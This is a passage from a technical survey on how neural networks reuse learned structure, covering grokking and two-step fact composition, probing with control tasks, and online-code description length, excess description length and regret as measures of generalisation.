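1. The lower layers, up to the fifth, look up the first fact. In the example, they take "Barack" and "wife" and produce a vector for "Michelle".
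2. Meanwhile, the second relation, "born in", passes through these layers without being used.
3. The upper layers, from the fifth to the eighth, take "Michelle" and "born in" and look up the second fact.

The second lookup uses different weights from the first, so the network needs another copy of every fact that it uses in the second step. Training leads the network to store this copy only for facts that occur as the second step of a training question. The reserved facts never do, so the upper layers don't contain them. The network therefore can't complete the second step for questions about reserved facts, even though its fifth layer produces the correct intermediate entity and a readout fitted there would suggest that it was halfway to the answer.

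The intermediate entity was already present at the fifth layer before grokking, but it had little effect on the answer. The network was probably using a stored table that went straight from each training question to its answer. The second lookup developed during grokking. The speed of this development depended on the ratio of two-step training questions to single facts, not on the total amount of data. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions about ordinary facts before it had finished fitting its training set.

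In a second task, the network could combine reserved facts, so the failure isn't a general one. Each of 1,000 entities had a value from 1 to 20 for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and the network had to determine which of two entities had the larger value or whether they were equal. Ten per cent of the values never appeared in a comparison during training, but after grokking, the network could compare these too. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the lower layers can look up both values at once and the upper layers compare them. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and it stores reserved values in the same place as the others.

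In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left the reserved values out of training entirely and gave the network only some comparisons between the entities with those values and ordinary entities. The network then answered 99.3% of a set of new comparisons correctly. It had inferred most of the missing values, even though no training example required it to state them. This is good evidence that the network used one representation of value for many comparisons, since a table of the training answers would not contain the new ones.

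### Equal accuracy, different use of new facts

Wang and colleagues suggested letting layers share memory, so that a fact learned in one place would be available in another. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* with a transformer that applies the same weights repeatedly instead of having separate weights for each layer. It learned to answer two-step questions about reserved facts. It fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps, produced the correct intermediate entity for the reserved facts after another 200,000, and gave stable correct answers after a million.

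The researchers then varied the training data. In one version, the reserved facts also appeared in two-step training questions, as both the first and the second fact. The network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps, so lengthy training was not essential. In another version, the reserved facts appeared only as the second fact. The accuracy curve again looked like grokking, but the network didn't arrive at its answers through the intermediate entity.

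He and colleagues continued training each network on 2,000 new single facts, mixed with 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions those old facts could answer. Networks that used the intermediate entity could immediately answer many two-step questions in which the new fact came first. The network that didn't use it learned the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. Its accuracy on the original reserved facts had been comparable, so good accuracy on held-out combinations was not enough to predict which networks could use new facts.

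Even the better networks failed when the new fact came second, despite producing the right intermediate entity. This is surprising, because the same weights that had just learned the new fact also performed the second lookup. The failure may be because the network learns "Michelle was born in 1964" with "Michelle" as an input, but in a two-step question "Michelle" is an intermediate result, and the two vectors may differ. If so, sharing weights makes a fact available everywhere only when the network also represents the entity the same way everywhere. He and colleagues found that the networks needed either another long period of training or many more examples with the new facts.

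Both studies trained transformers from scratch on invented facts, and in He and colleagues' study the weights could change while the networks learned the new facts. The results show that a network can store facts and still be unable to use them in an operation it has already learned, but not how often this happens in large language models, which are trained on the same fact in many contexts.

### A new task from familiar stages

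The recurrent network of Shan and colleagues keeps its weights fixed when the task as a whole is new. A second system switches on a separate set of weights for each stage of a task. The researchers trained the network on three tasks and then added a fourth.

| Task | Stages |
|---|---|
| Trained | wait, see a direction, respond towards it |
| Trained | wait, see a direction, respond away from it |
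| Trained | wait, see a direction, remember it, respond towards it |
| New | wait, see a direction, remember it, respond away from it |

The new task puts stages from earlier tasks in a new sequence. Shan and colleagues froze the recurrent network, including its input and output weights, so only the second system could learn which stages the task uses and in what order. Average accuracy reached about 83% within 40 trials. Three other methods, which had learned the same earlier tasks but could change all their weights, reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials.

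Because the recurrent weights were frozen, the responses in the new task must have come from computations learned for the earlier ones. Responding away from a remembered direction came from the second task, and holding a direction in memory came from the third. This shows what carried over more clearly than any of the arithmetic experiments do. The comparison with the other methods is less informative, since they had to adjust a whole network from a few hundred trials while the second system had only a sequence of stages to learn. An ordinary recurrent network, frozen in the same way and given a small trainable input to identify the new task, would make a fairer comparison.

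Transfer also depended on which stages two tasks shared. When the network learned one task after another, with its weights free to change, it usually learned the second faster than it would have from scratch. The exceptions were memory tasks that followed tasks with few of the same stages. The network learned these quickly at first but sometimes ended with a slightly larger error. When training moved on before the network had mastered a task, its error on that task often kept falling during the next one, provided the two shared stages.

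The stages depend on how the researchers describe the tasks. Their model treats responding towards a remembered direction and responding away from it as separate stages, because the response relates differently to what the network saw earlier. A single stage could instead cover moving in whatever direction the network has worked out, and Shan and colleagues note that ordinary recurrent networks trained on many tasks seem to arrive at this solution. The second system also merged waiting and remembering into one stage, because it can't separate computations that have the same inputs and correct outputs, even if the network has to do something different in each.

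## Measuring a held-out operation by code length

The arithmetic experiments reported transfer in training steps or in the share of pairs a network needed, and neither is easy to compare with accuracy at 16 labels. Code length puts such results on one scale, the number of bits needed to send a new operation's answers to someone who already has the inputs and the frozen encoder.

### When sharing is the shorter description

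Some yes/no operations on the numbers 0 to 11 give the same answer for every number in the same one of the six classes. One example is whether a number is at most one step from a multiple of six. A separate table for one such operation takes 12 bits, one per number. Alternatively, the operations can share a map that records each number's class. Naming one of six classes takes log₂ 6 bits, so the map takes 12 · log₂ 6, or about 31 bits. Each operation then needs only 6 bits, one per class.

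| Number of operations | Separate tables (bits) | Shared class map (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 37 |
| 5 | 60 | 61 |
| 6 | 72 | 67 |
| 20 | 240 | 151 |

Sharing gives the shorter description from the sixth operation on, but this crossover depends on how we write down the map. If the receiver knows that every class contains two numbers, there are only 10,395 ways to pair them up, and specifying one takes about 13.3 bits. Sharing then gives the shorter description from the third operation on.

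In both versions, describing one more operation takes 6 bits with the class map and 12 without it. This added length reveals reuse. The total length can be misleading, because after a single operation the shared description is three times as long as the table, even though it shortens the description of every later operation.

A rule with a shorter description also takes fewer examples to learn. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data needs roughly k/ε examples to reach an error of ε. The class map reduces the candidate rules for a new operation from 4,096 to 64, which shortens the description from 12 bits to 6 and halves the estimated number of examples.

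### Transmitting the readout along with the answers

A real readout is a set of weights, not a table. The receiver doesn't have these weights, so a fair code length has to include them in some way.

A two-part code transmits the weights θ first and then the answers:

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the representation of the i-th input, yᵢ is its correct answer and L(θ) is the number of bits for the weights. The tables above are two-part codes whose second term is zero. For neural networks, the first term is usually very large. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculate that a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. By comparison, the uniform code gives all K answers the same probability and takes n · log₂ K bits for n labels. The weights take about 200 times as many bits as the uniform code for the 50,000 training labels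 of CIFAR10.

The variational code reduces this cost by transmitting each weight only as precisely as the answers require. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution α over the weights. The sender then fits a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the rest. The length is

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where the average E is over weights drawn from β. KL(β‖α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) over the same weights, and it counts the bits spent on the weights. Suppose α for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β has mean 1 and standard deviation 1/8. This weight costs about 3 bits instead of 32. A weight for which β equals α costs nothing.

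With the online code, the sender transmits no weights at all. The receiver knows the readout's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure, including any random choices. After decoding one block of answers, the receiver can therefore train exactly the same readout that the sender uses for the next block. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θ_s are the weights after training on the first t_s answers, the length is

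L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θₛ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The sum covers all answers after the first block, and each term uses the weights from the end of the previous block. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes this code as particularly suitable for fine-tuning networks, because it is unclear how their number of weights relates to their effective complexity.

Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on whole networks trained on CIFAR10. The uniform code took 166 kilobits (thousands of bits), the best variational code 89.0 and the best online code 45.3. They also proved that no code is likely to compress random labels much. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ), any code for n uniformly random labels takes at least n · log₂ K − δ − 1 bits, where K is the number of classes. If CIFAR10's labels were random, the chance of saving more than 21 of the 166,000 bits would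 be below one in a million. The networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels perfectly, but the bits needed to describe their weights would cancel any saving on the labels.

Blier and Ollivier argued that the online code "contains" a description of the trained model, since the receiver ends up with both the answers and the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that this argument was heuristic, because the code encodes only the answers, not the weights. They prove a version of the claim for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, showing that the regret bounds the length of the model's description.

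### An online code for 64 answers

Suppose a new yes/no operation has 64 labels, split into blocks that end at labels 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The first block takes 4 bits to encode because the readout hasn't learned anything yet. The table covers readouts on two frozen encoders, A and B, and a readout that never improves on chance.

| Labels in the block | A, bits per label | A, bits | B, bits per label | B, bits | Chance, bits |
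|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 9–16 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 8 |
| 17–32 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 33–64 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 32 |
| Total | | 10.8 | | 19.6 | 64 |

Both encoders end at 0.05 bits per label, or a probability of about 0.97 for the correct answer, and are equally accurate by then, so comparing them only at the end would not distinguish them. The 8.8-bit difference in code length comes entirely from labels 5 to 32, when A's readout had already learned the rule and B's had not.

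For the twelve numbers, the online code recovers the marginal code lengths of 6 and 12 bits without an explicit table. Suppose we draw numbers at random with replacement and retrain the readout after every label. The readout gives each answer probability 1/2 if the number's class has not appeared before, and gives the correct answer probability 1 otherwise. Each class adds one bit to the code at its first appearance and nothing afterwards, so the expected length for k classes and n labels is k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ).

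| Labels | Six places (bits) | One entry per number (bits) | Gap in bits | Gap in error after these labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 5.9 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| 48 | 6.0 | 11.8 | 5.8 | 0.01 |

The gaps in error are half the worst-case gaps calculated earlier, because this readout guesses right half the time on a new class. The gap in error nearly vanishes with 48 labels, but the gap in bits keeps growing towards 6, because the length of an online code includes the extra bits from every early mistake. A researcher who doesn't know the number of classes can therefore use all the labels and still see the difference.

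The same property has a drawback, which Blier and Ollivier call the catch-up phenomenon. A large model may overfit the first few labels and make confident but wrong predictions on the next block, which then takes more bits to encode than it would with uniform guessing. On CIFAR10, one of their image networks encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but its total code length stayed above the uniform code's until 5,000. Switching between models as the data grows reduces these extra bits. With a few dozen labels, a poorly regularised readout could make a good encoder look worse than chance.

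### Arbitrary labels as a control

Before code length came into use, researchers mostly judged frozen language encoders by the accuracy of a readout, which they call a probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on whether the readout had done the learning itself. Their main operation was part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. No linguistic knowledge helps with such labels, so the readout has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

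The encoder was ELMo, a language model from 2018. The readouts below used its first layer above the word vectors.

| Readout | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large readout gained 0.1 points on the real tags and over 20 on the arbitrary ones, so its high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about the encoder. The usual way to restrain a readout was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout didn't reliably help, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did.

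Selectivity also distinguished encoders that had nearly the same accuracy. A linear readout of ELMo's second layer got 96.6% of the real tags right, and one of an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors got 96.3%. On the arbitrary tags, the figures were 65.2% and 75.7%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that readouts on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control's arbitrary task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for any new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a readout that prompts the language model instead of fitting a classifier to its vectors. This readout scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, only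 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective in the study. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite, and the paper questions the assumption that success on the control must come from the readout alone.

That assumption fails here. The arbitrary tag depends only on the word, so in the terms used for the twelve numbers, it is an operation compatible with grouping inputs by word. An encoder that gives every occurrence of a word the same vector makes this operation easy. High control accuracy may therefore reflect the encoder as much as the readout.

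*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. More recent experiments use controls designed to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits readouts that predict which vectors from a language model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into the model. Vectors from earlier positions succeed more often, so a readout could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 readouts in the main analysis beat the shuffled control on area under the ROC curve, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models. This area is the probability that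 a readout scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

### Equal accuracy, unequal code length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used code length to test frozen language encoders. They used Hewitt and Liang's data and a readout with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which was known to have low selectivity. Layer 0 of ELMo holds its context-independent word vectors.

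| Layer | Accuracy, real / arbitrary | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the readout was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because a word's vector determines its arbitrary tag but not whether "love" is a noun in a particular sentence. The code for the arbitrary tags was still over 60% longer. The readout stored far more to get these tags right. The variational method, which removes unneeded units, left 214 and 137 units in the two hidden layers for arbitrary tags, compared with 33 and 49 for real ones.

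Code length was also steadier than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight of ten readout designs, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. Which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but their code lengths stayed well apart. The two codes agreed closely, unlike in Blier and Ollivier's image experiments, and Voita and Titov suspect that the variational method used in those experiments caused the disagreement.

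Changes in code length from layer to layer are more informative about the encoder than the gap between real and arbitrary tags. That gap partly reflects the tags themselves, because real tags follow patterns, while a random tag for each of thousands of words takes many bits to describe whatever the encoder does. The code for arbitrary tags more than doubles in length from layer 0 to layer 2, which suggests that the higher layers make it harder to group inputs by word. The code for real tags is shortest at layer 1.

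Researchers have since used the online code on quite different encoders. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because the results of ordinary readouts depend heavily on their settings. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which studies a model that forecasts time series, combines it with a control task. The paper states in advance that the readout should shorten the code for the real labels, while the control code should stay at the uniform length or above it. This is stricter than requiring only that the two codes differ in length. ELMo's results on arbitrary tags would not meet this requirement, since even the longest code for those tags in the table was about seven times shorter than the uniform one.

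### The ranking depends on the number of labels

The length of an online code is the sum of a readout's losses over all the labels, so it depends on the number of labels. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing this number can reverse the ranking of two encoders.

In their example, each input is a string of d random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd. One representation is the correct answer, flipped with small probability α. The other is the raw input. A readout on the noisy answer is right with probability 1 − α from the start and never improves. A readout on the raw input can find the hidden positions by solving linear equations, and makes no mistakes once it has d linearly independent examples.

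For d = 100 and α = 0.1, a noisy answer leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, however many labels there are. With the raw input, a label takes one bit if the earlier examples don't determine it and none if they do, so the total never exceeds 100 bits. For 100 labels, the code is about 47 bits long with the noisy answer and about 99 with the raw input. For 1,000 labels, the lengths are 469 and 100 bits. The raw input gives the shorter code once there are more than about 213 labels.

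Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal in Voita and Titov's tagging task. With 461 labelled words, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) against 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 words, layer 1 had a much shorter code than layer 0, at 52,649 nats against 92,403. The finding that layer 1 is best for tagging therefore holds only for large datasets.

A compression score, the uniform code length divided by the online code length, still depends on the number of labels. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this score to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. Encoder A in the example with 64 labels would score 2.1 after 16 labels and 5.9 after 64, although neither the encoder nor the operation has changed. The score rises because most of the online code length comes from the early labels, so the average per label falls as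 more are added.

The number of labels can also change which rule gives the shortest description. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) score a rule by the bits needed to describe it plus a fixed loss for each label. Suppose a readout can use a digit's colour, at 10 bits for the rule and 0.5 bits per label, or its shape, at 100 bits for the rule and 0.1 bits per label. Colour gives the shorter total up to 225 labels, and shape does beyond that. In experiments with coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed the features they relied on as this trade-off predicts. A short code on a small dataset may therefore come from a shortcut that fails elsewhere, so the test data should include cases where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree.

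### Fixing the loss instead

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix how good the readout must become, rather than how many labels it gets. Let L(i) be the expected loss on new inputs of a readout fitted to i labels, and let ε be a loss that counts as solving the operation. The surplus description length adds up only the loss above ε:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε).

The sample complexity at ε is the smallest number of labels n for which L(n) ≤ ε. Once the readout's loss stays below ε, more data changes neither number.

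Suppose ε = 0.1 bits for encoders A and B, and the readout's expected loss throughout each block equals the code length per label in that block. A's total surplus is then 6.0 bits (3.6 in the first block, 1.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third), and its readout needs 16 labels. B's total surplus is 14.8 bits, and its readout needs 32 labels.

If the data runs out before any readout reaches ε, both measures give only a lower bound. Whitney and colleagues show why this is useful with three representations of handwritten digits, setting ε to 0.1 nats.

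| Representation | Code length, 60 labels (nats) | Code length, 31,936 labels (nats) | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR10 | 123 | 2,165 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 147 | 5,002 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder trained on the digits | 94 | 4,898 | more than 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input) has the shortest code, but no representation supports a good readout yet. The sample complexity is "more than 60" for all three, so it is too early to choose one. With the larger set, the network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles needs about a tenth as many labels as the raw pixels, which is good evidence of reuse.

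These measures require choosing ε instead of n, and the choice of ε can also reverse a ranking. In the parity example, the noisy answer is far better at ε = 0.5 bits, because its loss of 0.47 is already below ε. At ε = 0.1 its loss never gets low enough, and the raw input ranks higher. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input with all the data and using its loss as ε, which guarantees that the target is attainable. For reuse as defined here, the dependence on n is less of a defect than they imply, because reuse means success with few labels. A report of a code length should still state n and, where possible, show the whole curve.

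### When a short code counts as reuse

A code for a new operation may be short because the operation is easy. The comparison therefore has to change the encoder while keeping the operation, readout, labels, order and blocks the same. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) defines the quantity behind such tests as the shortest code a given class of models allows, so code length depends on both the readout and the encoder.

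The raw input and an untrained encoder of the same design, two of the baselines for accuracy, are essential here too. Voita and Titov used close equivalents of both on seven language operations. Their simple input was ELMo's layer 0, and their untrained encoder was a copy of ELMo with random weights above layer 0. The table gives their online code lengths, in kilobits, for four of the operations.

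| Operation | Layer 0 | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, the trained layer saves 270 kilobits compared with the word vectors, but the untrained layer already saves 168 of them by mixing in the surrounding words. Only the remaining 102 are evidence that training the upper layers helped. For types of phrase, the untrained layer accounts for only 68 of the 579 kilobits saved, so most of the saving comes from training. In the last row, the untrained layer is worse than the word vectors, and the trained layer saves only 9 kilobits compared with them. At layer 2, the variational code for this operation was even shorter with the untrained network (54.3 kilobits)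 than with the trained one (56.8), so the evidence that the operation reuses shared structure is weak.

Both networks used trained word vectors, so these figures understate what ELMo as a whole learned. A full test would also include a baseline on the raw characters and a baseline with random weights throughout.

The raw-input baseline also needs more than one type of readout. In the parity example, a weighted sum of the raw bits would do no better than chance when more than one position matters, while a readout that solves equations needs about 100 labels. If the encoder helps only the simple readout, it has reduced the computation needed but not the number of labels.

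The encoder's own bits can be left out of the code length only if its training used no labels from the new operation. Otherwise the encoder could have stored a table of the answers, which would make the online code short. A researcher who has already fitted readouts at several data budgets may not need to fit many new ones. For example, the budgets of Meng and colleagues double at each step, as the blocks of an online code often do. If each set of labels contains the previous one, the same readouts would provide most of an online code with little extra computation.

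Arbitrary labels can make this test sharper if they follow the required state. If a coin flip sets the label of each of the twelve numbers, the operation takes 12 bits on average with any encoder, by the counting argument for random labels. If one coin flip sets the label for all the numbers in each of the six classes, the operation takes 6 bits with the six-place encoder and 12 with an encoder that has one entry per number. These labels contain no pattern except the classes, so an easy rule or a shortcut can't explain the 6 bits saved.

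## Separating general information from stored examples in bits

An online code measures all the information a network had to learn to predict a set of answers, including anything it stored about individual examples. Comparing this total with the finished network's losses shows how much of that information also helps with new inputs. The comparison works both for a whole network training on its original operations and for a readout learning a new operation.

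### One training run, two comparisons

Suppose a network trains on n answers, and their online code length is C bits. After training, its average loss is L_train on those answers and L_test on new answers from the same source, both in bits per answer.

Regret compares the online code with the training answers under the final network:

regret = C − n · L_train.

Excess description length, which Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike introduced in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, compares it with the same number of fresh answers:

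excess = C − n · L_test.

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels C:

regret − excess = n · (L_test − L_train).

The difference in brackets is the generalisation gap. The equation holds exactly for any n, provided both quantities come from the same run and the same final network.

| Training answers | Online code (bits) | L_train | L_test | Regret | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
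| 1,000 coin flips, memorised | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 answers that follow a rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both sets together | 1,100 | 0 | 0.5 | 1,100 | 100 |

In the first row, the network can't predict any coin flip before training on it, so the code takes 1,000 bits. After training, it reproduces every flip it has seen and gives each new one probability 1/2. The second row is the earlier parity example with 100 binary digits, for a learner that solves equations. In the third row, the network trains on both sets, and half of the fresh answers are coin flips. Regret includes all 1,100 bits that the network learned, while the excess includes only the 100 that help with new inputs.

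### Reading the numbers from a training log

During the first pass through the data, every example is new to the network, so the loss on each batch, calculated before the weights change, is that batch's share of the online code. To get C, a researcher adds up the total loss, not the average, of each batch in the first pass and divides by ln 2 (about 0.693) if the losses are in nats. Later passes add nothing to C because the receiver already has all the answers. The researcher then evaluates the final network once on the training set and once on the test set.

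This takes less compute than retraining at every block, but it can make the code much longer. Suppose a network learns addition modulo 97 from half of the 9,409 pairs and makes almost no progress in its first pass, which is likely if it needs hundreds of passes to grok. The online code then takes about 4,704 · log₂ 97, or 31,000 bits. Once the network has memorised its training answers, its regret is about 31,000 bits and its excess is zero or less. After grokking, the test loss is near zero and the excess is also about 31,000 bits. The jump in the excess shows when the network generalised, but the 31,000 bits mostly reflect how little it learned from each example at first. A short program could encode the rule in far fewer bits.

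The excess therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the data, and Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons. For language models, they also recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. If a model must write "The answer is 12", it quickly learns to predict "The answer is", and the bits it saves on those words don't reflect learning arithmetic.

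A small test set can make the measurement unreliable, because the formula multiplies any error in L_test by n. If losses on single answers have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average over 100 test answers has a standard error of 0.1 bits. With 1,000 training answers, this becomes a standard error of 100 bits in the excess, as much as the parity rule contributes.

### Overconfident memorisation

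Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess is not negative if no training step raises the expected loss on fresh answers. The final network is then at least as good, on average, as every earlier version, and the expected excess is the sum of its improvements over them. Gradient descent with small enough steps can meet this condition, and so can training that stops before overfitting. Training far past the best stopping point can violate it, as can memorising at the expense of generalisation.

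The last exception matters for random labels. The paper concludes that the expected excess for these labels is zero, but part of its proof relies on the non-negativity theorem, whose condition a memorising network may not meet. The rest of the proof shows that no network can beat guessing on fresh random answers, so the test loss cannot be lower than the loss from guessing, but it could still be higher.

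Suppose the network that memorised 1,000 coin flips becomes overconfident in later passes. It gives its stored answers probability 0.97, but for every new input it also gives 0.97 to one of the two answers, and that answer is right half the time. The loss is 0.04 bits when the answer is right and 5.06 bits when it is wrong, so the average test loss is 2.55 bits, worse than the 1 bit from giving each answer probability 0.5.

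| Final network | n · L_train | n · L_test | Regret | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain about new inputs | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Overconfident about new inputs | 44 | 2,551 | 956 | −1,551 |

The negative value for general information, −1,551 bits, means that the network's predictions for new inputs got worse after the first pass. The difference between regret and excess is now 2,507 bits, although the labels contain only 1,000, so the generalisation gap doesn't measure the number of stored bits when a network is overconfident.

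### Rare rules and incomplete coverage

Since the excess uses the average test loss, a rule that applies to few inputs has little effect on it, even if the network learns the rule perfectly. For example, learning a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits. A researcher who cares about those inputs should test them separately.

Training only on the rare inputs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 training answers all follow the rare rule and their online code takes 100 bits. If the test set has the usual mixture, 99% of its answers take 1 bit each, and the excess is 100 − 990 = −890 bits. The network has learned the rule, but the calculation also includes the bits for common inputs, which the network never trained on. The non-negativity theorem excludes this case by requiring training and test data to come from the same distribution.

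The excess can also be low because training has covered too little of what a network must learn. Donoway and colleagues model a task with K separate concepts, each of which the network gets right only after seeing an example of it. The idealised readout for the twelve numbers works the same way. Its training loss is zero, so its regret is the online code length calculated earlier. With k classes and n labels, its test loss is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

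| Labels | Regret, six places | Excess, six places | Regret, one entry per number | Excess, one entry per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 48 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.8 | 11.1 |

With 8 labels, the six-place encoder has the higher excess, because each label also gives the answer for a second number. With 24 labels, its excess is lower, because there were only six classes to learn. A low excess can therefore mean either that a readout has learned little so far or that there was little to learn, and the test loss shows which is the case.

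After 48 labels, nearly all the information in the stored table counts as general, because the fresh answers come from the same twelve numbers and the labels already cover almost all of them. For the excess to exclude stored answers, the test inputs must not have appeared in training.

In the model with many concepts, the excess per example rises, peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of concepts, and then falls. With 1,000 concepts, the peak comes after about 1,800 examples, when the network has seen 83% of the concepts. Seeing all of them takes about 7,500 examples on average. Donoway and colleagues treat an early rise as a sign that training is teaching a model something new. If the model already has the ability and training only brings it out, they expect the excess per example to fall from the start.

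### Regret and the generalisation gap in image networks

Regret can be computed without a test set, so it would be useful if it could predict the generalisation gap. Yang and colleagues tested whether it does on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 networks differed in depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed, and each trained on a sample of 15,000 images. For the online code, the researchers split the training data into up to 40 blocks of increasing size. They then compared regret per image with the gap between training and test performance, leaving out CIFAR-10 networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less.

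| Measure, on CIFAR10 | Correlation with the gap in loss | Correlation with the gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Estimated information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Best of the other five measures | 0.84 | 0.72 |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points lie to a straight line. The figures for the other measures come from an earlier study with the same settings. Regret had a smaller lead in rank correlation, which compares only the order of the networks. Its rank correlation with the gap in loss was 0.88, and the best of the others reached 0.85. On CIFAR-100, the Pearson correlations for regret were again about 0.9 or higher. Three networks there had negative regret, and all three fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

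The earlier equation explains part of this agreement. Dividing it by n gives

regret / n = excess / n + (L_test − L_train),

so regret per picture contains the gap in loss as one of its two terms. An online code is also a kind of test, because each block consists of pictures that the network hasn't trained on yet. A network that predicts these blocks badly will usually do badly on the test set as well.

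The result is still useful when no pictures can be set aside for a test. But it comes from networks that learned the same classification from similar data, and higher regret doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap when the tasks differ. The parity rule, for example, has a regret of 100 bits and no gap.

### The assumption and bound behind regret

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the information, in bits, that the final weights carry about the training answers, given the inputs.

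The theorem assumes that someone who knows the inputs, the training procedure and the final weights can't assign the full list of correct training answers a higher probability than the network does. This is plausible if many different lists of answers would have led to the same weights. Yang and colleagues note that the assumption can fail under strong memorisation, when the weights almost identify the list, and that nobody can check it directly for real networks.

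The overconfident network, for example, gives each stored coin flip probability 0.97, so it gives the full list probability 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁴⁴. Someone with the weights could read off the network's most probable answer for each input and be almost certain of the list. The weights therefore contain roughly 1,000 bits of information about the answers, but the regret is only 956 bits.

The shortfall is 44 bits, which equals the network's remaining loss on its training answers. It can't be larger than that loss, because the other person's probability can't exceed 1. So the theorem is nearly right for a network that fits its training answers almost perfectly, even when the theorem's assumption fails.

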